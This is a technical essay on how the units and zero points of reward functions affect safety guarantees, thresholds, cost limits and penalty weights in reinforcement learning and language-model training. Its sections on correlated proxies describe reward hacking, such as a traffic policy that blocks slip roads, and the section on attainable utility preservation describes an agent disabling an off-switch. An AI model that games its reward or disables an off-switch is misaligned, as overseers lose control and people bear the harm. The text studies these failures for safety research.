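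The usefulness of the upper bound depends on U, which we can work out for a simple case. Let n be the best return minus the worst, and let m be the largest difference between the two standardised rewards on any transition. If that difference is d, a policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most d/(1 − γ). So if the proxy ranks one policy above another, the first can be worse under the true standardised reward by at most 2d/(1 − γ). The standardised returns span exactly 1, so U = 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. To guarantee a normalised regret of at most 10% at γ = 0.9, the standardised rewards must agree to within 0.005 on every transition. This is demanding, because the discount-weighted average reward per step differs by only 0.1 between the best and worst policies. The bound also limits regret only as a percentage of the span of returns, so if a newly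 possible catastrophe widens that span, the same percentage permits a larger loss.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures tracked regret across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated regret using only optimal policies. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. A different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while one pair of norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's adjustment to 0.052. These correlations show that the distances are useful for ranking proxies, but a high correlation does not bound regret, because a few pairs with small distances could still have large regrets.

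In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the actual distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward that added a second target and 1.71 for the negated reward. These estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but sampling noise only increases an estimate, so a safety rule that required a distance below 0.5 would have rejected the shaped copy, which is a perfect proxy.

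### The spread of rewards under a base policy

Designers often know little about the worst possible policy but have good records of one already in use. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use such a base policy to set the unit, σ, which is the standard deviation of the reward per step under that policy. They multiply returns by 1 − γ to make J an average reward per step, comparable with σ.

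Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy R̃ r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward R over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars drive as people normally do. A system trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while other cars waited indefinitely. They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy's. This definition depends only on which of the two returns is larger, so it is invariant to shifting the reward and to rescaling it by a positive factor.

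Their main theorem covers any policy π that never takes an action in a state where the base policy never takes it:

[J(π, R) − J(base, R)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(base, R̃)]/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) }.

Here χ² measures how far π's behaviour departs from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of π's visit frequency to the base policy's for each state-action pair, averaged over π's visits, minus 1. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy improvement of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward improves by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. If the proxy improves by 0.6 standard deviations or less, the bound does not guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

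The proof first subtracts each reward's mean under the base policy and divides by its standard deviation, which gives Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. Under the base policy, the difference Z̃ − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to π changes this mean by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). The mean of Z̃ under π therefore exceeds r times the mean of Z by at most this amount, and rearranging gives the theorem.

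Rescaling or shifting the reward changes neither side of the theorem. Subtracting the base policy's return removes any shift, and dividing by σ removes the unit. Correlation is unaffected by either change, and χ² depends only on behaviour. The true reward and the proxy can therefore have different units and zeros, which matters when the proxy is learned from comparisons. A policy with a return of −900 doesn't affect the normaliser unless it changes what the base policy does.

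Potential shaping can still change both sides, because σ describes individual steps. Shaping the true reward could raise σ_R from 1 to 10 without changing any difference between returns, so an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations would become one of 0.05. It would usually change r as well. The theorem is true for every shaped version of the rewards, but the guarantee differs between versions. Anyone who uses the theorem should therefore publish the reward function along with σ and r, and explain how they estimated r, since calculating it exactly requires the true reward.

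Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a bound on regret. If the base policy is within ε standard deviations of the best policy, the regret of π, measured in standard deviations, is at most ε minus the right side of the theorem. But the number of standard deviations is a poor measure of how serious a loss is. A very consistent base policy has a small σ, so a trivial loss may span several standard deviations. If the base policy is erratic, even a serious loss may be smaller than σ.

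### How much of the gap the method closed

The theorem suggests training on the proxy with a penalty for large values of χ². The usual penalty in training language models measures only how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the base policy's, so it can stay small even when the actions lead to very different outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin each time eventually took patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

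Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty and reported the true returns. Raw returns aren't comparable across tasks, so the table gives the share of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward that each penalty closes. For glucose, this share is (−47.6 + 72.6)/(−43.4 + 72.6), or about 86%. The table covers the best penalty on state visits and the usual penalty on action probabilities, known as the KL penalty.

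| Task | Base policy | Best penalty on visits | Trained on true reward | Share of gap closed | Share with usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% | 70% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% | 1% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% | −3% |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% | 18% |

The difference between tasks is easier to see in the shares than in the raw numbers. With a penalty, training improved on the base policy in every task, but in the pandemic task, where the policy sets lockdown rules, it achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. That result came from a KL penalty on the states visited; a χ² penalty achieved 16% at best. Without any penalty, training on the proxy lowered the glucose return to −599,000, a loss of about 18 times the gap.

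The 124% in the tomato task, a small grid world, shows that the upper comparator, a policy trained on the true reward, was not the best possible. A fifth task, which trained a language model, had no such comparator, so although the χ² penalty improved on the base policy (16.94 against 16.37), we can't express the improvement as a share of the gap between the base policy and a comparator. The figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which a designer couldn't identify without access to the true reward.

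Staying close to a base policy is of limited use if that policy is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead corrects the proxy itself. People compare runs of the policy that maximises the proxy with runs of a reference policy, and the method uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the proxy. On a set of reward-hacking tasks, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. This method also depends on the reward's unit, because it fits the corrected reward using a Bradley–Terry model with a fixed β, so multiplying the proxy by ten beforehand changes the correction it has to learn.

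### Regret and win rate

Language model developers often report a win rate instead of regret. A win rate is how often one model's response scores higher than another's. It needs no normaliser because it depends only on which score is higher, so it stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores. But it doesn't measure the size of the wins and losses. A model that is better by 0.1 in 99% of cases and worse by 100 in the other 1% has a win rate of 99%, yet its average score is lower by about 0.9.

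*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) contrasts the two measures for best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the same reward model judges the result, the win rate against a single ordinary response is n/(n + 1). The ordinary response and the n candidates are all drawn from the same language model, so each is equally likely to have the highest score, and the ordinary response wins with probability 1/(n + 1). With 99 candidates the win rate is 99% whatever the quality of the reward model, even if it gives each possible response a random score.

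Regret under the true reward can also grow. With more responses to choose from, the winner is more likely to have a high score because the reward model overrates it. Jain and colleagues cite a proof that the regret of best-of-n can grow roughly in proportion to √n times the reward model's typical error. As a remedy, they add random noise to the scores before picking, which also protects the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. The noise caps the win rate below 100% and limits how much the selected response benefits from the reward model's errors.

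With the best amount of noise and enough responses, the regret is at most 3ε√C, where ε is the reward model's typical error and C measures how far the comparison policy departs from the original model. In one of the paper's examples, ε = 0.35 and C = 2, which gives a bound of about 1.5. If true rewards lie between 0 and 5, that is about 30% of the range. If they lie between 0 and 1, the bound rules nothing out, because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

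The error ε also depends on the reward model's zero point. Adding 10 to all its scores doesn't change which response scores highest, but it raises the typical error from 0.35 to about 10. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the errors average zero. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't automatically meet that assumption, because its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Its unit may also differ from the true reward's. Before using the bound, a developer would have to put both rewards on the same scale, for instance by having people directly rate some of the responses to each prompt.

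## Thresholds, cost limits and penalty weights

Many safety rules contain a number, such as a minimum return, a cost limit or a penalty weight. The number has a unit and often a zero point, so it keeps its meaning only if the designer converts it whenever the reward function changes.

### Minimum returns

Suppose a designer wants a system that does well enough instead of as well as possible, and programs it to accept any policy with a return of at least 50, called its aspiration level. In the four-policy example, this level admits the best policy, the candidate and present practice, which have returns of 100, 90 and 60. Like the minimum return of 90 discussed earlier, the level has to be rescaled and shifted along with the returns. If the designer subtracts 80 from every return, the converted level is −30 and the same three policies pass. If the designer leaves the level at 50, no policy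 passes, because the highest return is now 20. If the designer instead adds 900 to every original return and leaves the level at 50, all four policies pass.

The system accepts bad policies if the threshold is too low, but a threshold that is too high can make it search endlessly for better ones, so that it behaves like the maximiser the designer wanted to avoid.

Converting the level is harder if the system applies it in every state. For example, a monitor might hand control to a person whenever the expected return from the current state falls below 50. Potential shaping lowers the expected return from state s by Φ(s), so the level there must be 50 − Φ(s). Unless the potential is the same everywhere, a monitor with one level for all states would interrupt too often where the potential is high and too rarely where it is low.

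### No worse than present practice, minus some slack

A designer can avoid the arbitrary zero by comparing a new policy with the one in use:

J(new) ≥ J(present) − ζ,

where ζ is the loss the designer will tolerate. As with regret, a shift cancels, but rescaling multiplies the returns and not ζ. With ζ = 5, a new policy with a return of 57 passes against present practice's 60. If the rewards double, its return is 114 and the requirement is 115, so it fails. If the designer divides the original rewards by 20, present practice has a return of 3 and the requirement is −2, so even the worst policy passes.

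The rule is therefore invariant exactly when ζ is 0, since it then depends only on which return is larger. For any positive ζ, the rule rejects a given policy that is worse than present practice if the unit of reward is small enough, and admits it if the unit is large enough. Requiring an improvement, which amounts to a negative ζ, has the same problem.

Evaluators usually need some slack, because they estimate returns from a limited number of runs. With no slack, a policy exactly as good as present practice would fail about half the time. To allow for this, they can compute a 95% confidence interval for the difference in returns and reject the new policy only if the whole interval is below zero. An interval based on the sample mean and standard deviation scales with the rewards, so the result doesn't depend on the unit. But with few runs, the interval is so wide that almost any policy would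 pass, so the rule also has to set a minimum number of runs.

Stating the slack as a percentage of present practice's return makes the requirement depend on the reward's zero point again. A 95% requirement permits a loss of 3 when present practice has a return of 60, but a loss of 48 when a shift raises that return to 960. After the shift of −80, present practice has a return of −20 and the required return is −19, so present practice itself fails the requirement.

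### Cost limits

Safety engineers often put a separate limit on harm instead of including it in the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step produces a reward and a cost. The designer looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected discounted cost is at most a limit d.

The reward and the cost each have their own unit and zero. Rescaling or shifting the reward, where the task allows a shift, doesn't change which policies meet the cost limit d or which of them is best. Doubling the cost requires doubling d to keep the same policies within the limit. For the same reason, in a never-ending process with discount factor γ, adding b to the cost at each step requires adding b/(1 − γ) to d. If the cost counts a harm and so has a natural zero, a limit of 0 means "no harm" in any unit.

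What a positive limit on a count allows still depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose each near miss adds 1 to the cost, before discounting, and the limit is 1. If near misses occur in a fraction p of steps, their expected discounted total is p/(1 − γ). The limit then allows them in 10% of steps at γ = 0.9, but in only 1% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a near miss after 100 steps adds only 0.37, so two that late fit under the limit. Because the limit applies to an average over runs, it also permits a total cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred if the other runs total zero.

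### When the objective and the constraint have different units

*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) studies how to optimise one unknown function while keeping another within a limit. In its main example, doctors look for the most effective combination of drug doses without exceeding a toxicity limit h. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for the efficacy and toxicity of each combination, and tries only combinations whose highest plausible toxicity is at most h. Its regret is the total efficacy lost over all trials, compared with always using the best safe combination.

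The analysis assumes that toxicity rises with the dose of one particular drug, by at least L_g per unit. Efficacy rises by at most L_f per unit of the same dose. Let U_f and U_g stand for the accumulated uncertainty about efficacy and toxicity, and let L = L_f/L_g. Leaving out constants, the paper's main bound on regret is

(1 + L)(U_f + U_g),

and a refined version is

U_f + L·U_g.

The main bound adds a quantity in efficacy units to one in toxicity units. The table shows both bounds for a made-up example, before and after the units are changed.

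| Change of unit | L | U_f | U_g | Main bound | Refined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| toxicity × 1,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 100,000 | about 100,200 | 200 |
| toxicity ÷ 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | about 100,200 | 200 |
| efficacy × 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 12,100 | 2,000 |

The refined bound scales with efficacy, as regret does, and doesn't change when the toxicity unit changes. An error of e in the toxicity estimate misplaces the safe dose by at most e/L_g, which reduces efficacy by at most e·L_f/L_g. So L converts toxicity errors into efficacy losses. The main bound holds in every row, but in the two middle rows it is about 500 times as large as the refined one.

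The unit also affects which doses patients receive. At the edge of the safe region, the simpler algorithm compares its uncertainty about efficacy directly with its uncertainty about toxicity, and picks the combination where the larger of the two is greatest. If doctors record toxicity in a smaller unit, the numbers grow and the algorithm uses more trials to learn about toxicity. The refined algorithm first multiplies the toxicity uncertainty by L, which makes it rely more heavily on L_f and L_g. Doctors have to supply these values, so Losalka and Scarlett mainly use the simpler version. In a simulated drug trial, that version chose no unsafe doses and its average regret per trial fell over time.

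Shifting efficacy by a constant doesn't change the regret but can weaken both bounds. The bounds depend on an assumed limit on the size of the efficacy function, and the statistical model starts from a mean of zero, so a function far from zero needs wider ranges of plausible values.

### Safety margins

A cost limit restricts a total, but some failures must never happen even once. For these, engineers can define a safety margin g(s) that is negative in failure states and at least zero elsewhere, such as a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle minus the minimum allowed. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build on a known equation for the safety value of a policy. Leaving out the adversary that disturbs the robot in their model, the equation is

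V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ·min{g(s), E[V(s')]},

where s' is the next state. As γ approaches 1 in a predictable environment, V(s) approaches the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts in s. The policy keeps the robot safe from s if V(s) is at least 0.

Multiplying g by any positive K multiplies V by K, so the sign of V doesn't change and the safety verdict is the same whether g is measured in metres or centimetres. Adding a constant b to g adds b to V, because the equation takes a minimum and an average rather than a sum, so the threshold has to move from 0 to b. The designer has no reason to add a constant, because a margin of zero marks the boundary of failure.

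A unit becomes necessary when the same system also pursues a reward. Rao and colleagues train a single policy for both goals by capping the expected return at the safety value, which means comparing reward with distance. They multiply the margin by a scale K to make the comparison work. To prove that the learned policy earns the highest return available to any safe policy, they require

K ≥ (2 − γ)R_max / [(1 − γ)δ],

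where R_max is the largest possible reward and δ is the lowest safety value, before scaling, of any safe policy the method might learn. With R_max = 1, δ = 0.1 metres and γ = 0.9, K has to be at least 110. At γ = 0.99 it has to be at least 1,010. Doubling the rewards doubles the required K, and measuring the margin in centimetres divides it by 100. Raising every reward by 100 leaves a never-ending task the same but raises R_max from 1 to 101, so K also has to be 101 times as large.

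The proof that training preserves safety also requires a minimum K that grows with R_max. The guarantee about learning a safe policy therefore depends on the reward's unit, although checking whether a given policy is safe does not. If K is large enough for safety but too small for the best return, the loss in return is at most what an extra safety margin of (2 − γ)R_max/[(1 − γ)K] would cause. Rao and colleagues suggest setting K as high as is practical, but warn that a very large K can make training numerically unstable.

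In tests on 11 simulated robot tasks, the average cost of a version with neural networks never exceeded 0.03. The theorems apply to finite tables of states and actions, and according to the paper, the strict guarantee does not hold with neural networks.

### Limits on bad runs

An average can obscure a few disastrous runs, so some criteria are based on the distribution of returns. For example, a designer might require that at most 5% of runs have a return below 40. If each run's return G becomes aG + B, the 40 has to become 40a + B, but the 5% stays the same because it is a probability.

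The 5% quantile is the return that separates the worst 5% of runs from the rest. Choosing the policy with the highest 5% quantile requires only a ranking of outcomes, so any increasing transformation of their values leaves the choice unchanged. A numerical cut-off on the quantile must be converted by the same transformation, but the designer can avoid this by naming an outcome instead of a number, as in "at least 95% of runs turn out no worse than a delivery that is one hour late".

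The ranking has to be of whole runs, because taking the square root of each step's reward keeps the individual rewards in order but can reorder the runs. For example, a run with rewards of 9 and 0 has a higher total than a run with rewards of 4 and 4 (9 versus 8), but a lower total after taking square roots (3 versus 4).

A quantile also ignores how bad the worst runs are. If 4% of runs have a return of 0 and the rest have 100, the 5% quantile is 100, and it stays 100 if the zeros become −1,000,000. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, corrects this by averaging the returns of the worst 5% of runs. Positive rescaling and shifting don't change which runs those are, so

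CVaR(aG + B) = a·CVaR(G) + B.

Comparing two policies by CVaR is therefore invariant, while a minimum CVaR is covariant.

Comparing policies by CVaR requires more than a ranking of returns, because CVaR averages the returns of the worst runs. Suppose the worst 5% of one policy's runs are split equally between returns of 0 and 10, and the worst 5% of another's all have a return of 4. The first policy has the higher CVaR, 5 against 4. Replacing each return with its square root keeps the returns in the same order, but the first policy now has the lower CVaR, 1.58 against 2.

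| Measure of a policy's runs | After each return G becomes aG + B | Does any increasing change to the outcomes keep the comparison between two policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | a times the old value, plus B | no |
| 5% quantile | a times the old value, plus B | yes |
| Probability of a return below c | the same, if c becomes ac + B | yes, if c is converted |
| CVaR | a times the old value, plus B | no |
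| Standard deviation | a times the old value | no |
| Variance | a² times the old value | no |

Adding up the coefficients also works as a test for comparisons that mix these measures. The expected return, the quantile and CVaR all shift by B, so "the candidate's CVaR is at least present practice's expected return" is invariant. This rule is strict because it requires the candidate's worst runs to be at least as good on average as all runs under present practice.

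Variance is more troublesome because multiplying rewards by a constant multiplies their variance by the square of that constant. Suppose a designer scores policies by expected return minus 0.1 times the variance. A candidate policy with a return of 90 and a standard deviation of 10 scores 90 − 10 = 80. The current policy, with a return of 60 and a standard deviation of 2, scores 60 − 0.4 = 59.6. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the candidate scores 900 − 1,000 = −100 and the current policy scores 600 − 40 = 560, which reverses the ranking. To keep the original ranking, the designer has to divide the weight by ten. A weight on the standard deviation can stay the same, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor as the return.

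The redistribution described earlier can break criteria about bad runs even though it preserves expected returns. Potential shaping can also break them, because it subtracts Φ(s₀) from each run's return. If runs start in states with different potentials, their returns change by different amounts. These criteria therefore allow only the changes that preserve preferences between all gambles over runs.

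### The weight on a penalty

Instead of setting a limit, designers often subtract a penalty from the reward and maximise

return − λ × penalty.

The weight λ converts units of penalty into units of reward. To preserve the trade-off between them, multiplying the reward by a requires multiplying λ by a, and multiplying the penalty by k requires dividing λ by k. In the table, the four policies have invented penalties, and λ stays at 1 while the reward's unit changes.

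| Policy | Original return | Penalty | Score with original returns | Score with returns ÷ 10 | Score with returns × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 | 60 | 40 | −50 | **940** |
| Candidate | 90 | 20 | **70** | −11 | 880 |
| Present practice | 60 | 10 | 50 | −4 | 590 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

Depending on the unit of reward, the same penalty weight can select the candidate, the policy that was worst before the penalty, or the policy with the largest penalty. Readers therefore can't tell how cautious a system is from a report that it used "a safety penalty with λ = 1". Shifting every return by the same amount doesn't affect which policy is selected, because every score changes equally.

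### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a penalty for systems whose reward function may be wrong. If a system breaks equipment while pursuing a faulty reward, correcting the reward can't undo the damage. The method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes actions that change how well the system could pursue other goals.

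The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best attainable expected return after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|,

and the system maximises the discounted sum of

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s).

In a never-ending process, changing every auxiliary reward from x to cx + b changes each Q to cQ + b/(1 − γ). The constant cancels in the subtractions, so the penalty is multiplied by c. The scale term is meant to remove c as well. When all auxiliary rewards are positive, the default scale term is the total attainable return after doing nothing, Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅), which depends on b.

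Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, γ = 0.9, and an action lowers the attainable return from 5 to 4. The scaled penalty is 1/5 = 0.2. Adding 1 to the auxiliary reward at each step changes the attainable returns to 15 and 14, so the scaled penalty falls to 1/15, or about 0.07. If the action is worth 0.1 and λ = 0.67, its score rises from −0.034 to 0.055, and the system takes it instead of rejecting it. The paper's experiments used auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.996. In a never-ending task with these values, each attainable return is at most 250, and adding 1 to every reward raises it by 250, so the scaled penalty would fall by at least half.

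According to Proposition 1 in the paper, rescaling and shifting all the auxiliary rewards in the same way does not affect the method if the scale term is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild action. In the example, suppose a mild action lowers the attainable return from 5 to 4.5. The first action then has a scaled penalty of 1/0.5 = 2 before and after the shift, so it has twice the impact of the mild one. The mild action must have some impact, or the scale would be zero. The auxiliary rewards also need a common unit, because multiplying only one of them by ten gives it ten times the influence.

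The second part of the proposition concerns the main reward. If R becomes cR + b, the designer has to multiply λ by c, which gives

cR + b − cλ·Penalty/Scale = c(R − λ·Penalty/Scale) + b.

The whole objective is then rescaled and shifted, so the best policy stays the same, again assuming that the process never ends.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. They report that the agent never reaches the goal once λ exceeds 1, even though the auxiliary rewards are random and the environments differ. After the episode ends, every attainable return is 0, so the penalty for ending it equals the default scale term. The net reward for reaching the goal is therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 1.

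The limit is 1 only because the goal is worth 1. If the goal were worth 10, the agent would reach it for any λ below 10, and the paper's default of 0.67 would correspond to 6.7. Keeping λ at 0.67 would make the penalty only a tenth as strong relative to the goal. In one test, the agent had to disable an off-switch to reach the goal. A version that learned by trial and error left the switch alone only when λ exceeded 1, while a version that used a model to look nine steps ahead left it alone at λ = 0.67. With a goal worth 10, the trial-and-error version would disable the switch unless λ exceeded 10.

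Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This procedure depends less on the unit of reward than any fixed λ does, because a designer who works with larger rewards will stop at a larger λ.

### The KL weight in language-model training

The usual KL penalty on a language model is a weight λ times the KL divergence between its response probabilities and those of a reference model. For a reward R(x, y) of response y to prompt x, the policy that maximises expected reward minus this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

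(its probability under the reference model) × exp(R(x, y)/λ).

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the trained model, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Rescaling the scores while λ stays fixed does change it, because the formula depends on R/λ. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 1. With λ = 1, the trained model gives the better one 73% of their combined probability. If the scores double while λ stays at 1, this rises to 88%. With the original scores and λ = 0.1, the better response is about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

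A published KL weight is therefore hard to interpret without the reward model's unit. If developers fixed that unit by setting β = 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, a KL weight of λ = 1 makes the trained model favour the better of two responses as often as people do, provided both were equally likely under the reference model. A smaller λ makes it favour the better response more strongly.

A limit on the KL divergence needs no conversion when the reward is rescaled, because the divergence depends only on the response probabilities. Maximising reward within a fixed KL limit therefore gives the same policy whatever unit the reward is measured in.

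### Lagrange multipliers

Algorithms for constrained decision processes usually turn the limit into a penalty whose weight they adjust during training. They look for the policy that maximises

J_r(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d],

where J_r is the expected return and J_c the expected cost, and they raise λ while the cost exceeds the limit d and lower it, but never below 0, while the cost is under the limit. The final λ is called the Lagrange multiplier.

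If the penalties in the four-policy table are treated as costs and d = 30, the best permitted choice is to run the candidate with probability 75% and the best policy with probability 25%, for an expected cost of 30 and an expected return of 92.5. The multiplier λ is 0.25, since at that weight both policies have the same score, 90 − 0.25 × 20 = 100 − 0.25 × 60 = 85. It also equals the expected return gained by raising the limit by 1. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises λ to 2.5 but doesn't change the chosen policies, so a designer who sets d doesn't have to convert λ, provided the algorithm finds the right value.

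The number of updates needed to reach that value does depend on the unit. Suppose the algorithm starts at λ = 0 and adds 0.001 times the excess cost at each update. While the system runs the best policy, the excess is 30, so λ grows by 0.03 per update and passes 0.25 after nine updates. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 means λ has to pass 250, which takes more than 8,300 updates. The system exceeds its cost limit throughout, and training may stop before λ is large enough.

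Lagrangian methods can be unreliable in practice. Rao and colleagues compared their method with PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method, which had a cost limit of 0. On one version of a simulated running task, PPO-Lag's average cost was 153, with a standard deviation of 341 over five training runs, which suggests that a single run failed badly. On another version, its average cost was 0.36. The comparison doesn't show whether the units of reward and cost affected these results.

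A weight needs no conversion if the two terms it balances have the same unit. Park and colleagues learn value estimates by minimising the estimates plus penalties for violating the inequalities that correct values satisfy. The estimates and violations are both in reward units, so the multipliers on the violations are plain numbers. But the method also penalises the square of each violation, with a coefficient ρ that has to be divided by ten if the rewards are multiplied by ten. The average success rate over ten tasks was 31% at ρ = 0.01, 58% at 0.1 and 48% at 1. Keeping ρ at 0.1 after multiplying the rewards by ten makes the objective equivalent to the one with ρ = 1 and the original rewards.

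### Training methods that normalise rewards

Some training algorithms remove the unit themselves. One is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) describe and extend in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them and computes each response's advantage:

(its score − the group's mean score) / (the group's standard deviation + ε),

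where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the mean score for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation plus a small constant, ε. Ignoring ε, scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 120, 140, 140 and 160 give the same advantages. Apart from the effect of ε, any positive rescaling and shift leaves the advantages unchanged, even if each prompt has a different one. This suits rewards learned from comparisons within each prompt, because their zero point is arbitrary for every prompt. The weight on GRPO's KL penalty also doesn't need converting when the scores double, because the advantages stay the same.

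Standardising also discards differences that may matter. Scores of 3.99, 4, 4 and 4.01 give the same advantages as 2, 4, 4 and 6, so a trivial difference in style can influence training as much as a serious difference in safety. In terms of the original scores, the KL weight is roughly multiplied by the group's standard deviation, so the penalty on moving away from the reference model is relatively weak for prompts where the scores hardly differ. Standardising removes the zero point too, so if every response to a prompt is harmful, training still makes the least harmful ones more likely.

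Umer and colleagues score responses on three dimensions, roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. They standardise each dimension separately before computing a weighted sum, so none dominates just because its numbers are large. The weights therefore apply to standard deviations within the current group. As a model becomes uniformly safe, the spread in safety scores shrinks, and the same weight magnifies smaller and smaller differences.

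Their method achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, against 41.9% for GRPO with a single score. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of standardising each dimension, because the method also used a different kind of reward model and adjusted the weights during training.

Other algorithms divide by the typical size of the value estimates. Park and colleagues train a policy on two terms, one that favours actions with a high expected return Q and one, weighted by α, that imitates the actions in a dataset. As described earlier, shifting the reward changes the balance between these terms if the first is divided by the average size of Q. In tasks that never end, dividing by the average size of Q − V instead prevents this.

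Suppose two actions have Q values of 12 and 10, and V is 11. Dividing by the average size of Q, which is 11, gives a gap of 0.18 between the actions. At the paper's discount of 0.995, adding 1 to every reward adds 200 to every value, so the gap shrinks to 2/211, or about 0.009. With this smaller gap, the policy imitates the dataset far more closely, although the task is the same. Dividing by the average size of Q − V, which is 1, gives a gap of 2 before and after the shift.

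Across the ten environments, the average size of Q − V varied 25-fold. Dividing by the size of Q reduced this variation only to 15-fold, because Q consisted mostly of a large baseline that was the same for every action. With one value of α for all environments, the best average success rate was 49% when dividing by the size of Q − V, 30% with the size of Q and 25% with no normalisation. In a separate comparison, dividing by the size of Q instead of Q − V lowered the rate only from 47.6% to 46.3%, probably because α was tuned for each environment, and avoiding that tuning is the main benefit of an invariant normaliser.

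Normalisation inside the algorithm protects only the training step. If developers train with standardised advantages but release only responses that score at least 5, the release rule still uses the raw scores, and they have to convert the threshold to the new scale whenever they retrain or replace the reward model.

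## Guarantees that cover several reward functions at once

A designer may have to satisfy several reward functions at once. These may be rival guesses at one true reward, or represent different people or goals, such as helpfulness and safety. Each function has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so someone could rescale or shift one without changing the others. A criterion that survives these changes with a single reward can therefore fail when it depends on weighing one reward against another.

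### Worst case, largest regret and weighted sum

Under one reward, policy A has a return of 10 and policy B has 6. Under a second reward, A has 2 and B has 5. The table shows which policy a designer would choose by each of three common criteria, before and after changes to the second reward that don't affect how it ranks policies.

| Second reward | Returns of A | Returns of B | Highest worst case | Smallest maximum regret | Highest sum |
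|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10 and 2 | 6 and 5 | B (5 against 2) | A (3 against 4) | A (12 against 11) |
| plus 10 | 10 and 12 | 6 and 15 | A (10 against 6) | A (3 against 4) | A (22 against 21) |
| doubled | 10 and 4 | 6 and 10 | B (6 against 4) | B (4 against 6) | B (16 against 14) |

Finding the worst case means comparing a return under one reward with a return under the other, so the two rewards need a common zero and a common unit. Minimising the largest regret, or minimax regret, needs only a common unit, because the shift cancels when we subtract each return from the best return under the same reward. Mixing the policies at random doesn't remove the dependence on the unit. The mixture that minimises the largest regret would run A 57% of the time with the original rewards and 40% after the doubling.

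Shifts also don't affect which choice a weighted sum favours, but relative scale does. With weights w₁ and w₂, the sum favours A when 4w₁ > 3w₂, so doubling the second reward has the same effect as doubling its weight. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) study agents that are unsure which ethical theory is right and weight each theory by their credence (degree of belief) in it. They point out that a theory measured in millionths of a unit would get far too much influence.

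No formula can solve this problem using only the four returns of A and B. If A has the higher return under the first reward and B has the higher return under the second, rescaling and shifting each reward separately can turn the returns of A and B into 1 and 0 under the first and 0 and 1 under the second. An invariant rule must therefore treat all such pairs of policies alike, whether the gap under the second reward is small or large. To take the size of the gaps into account, the rule must use a third policy's returns, which can then affect the choice between A and B.

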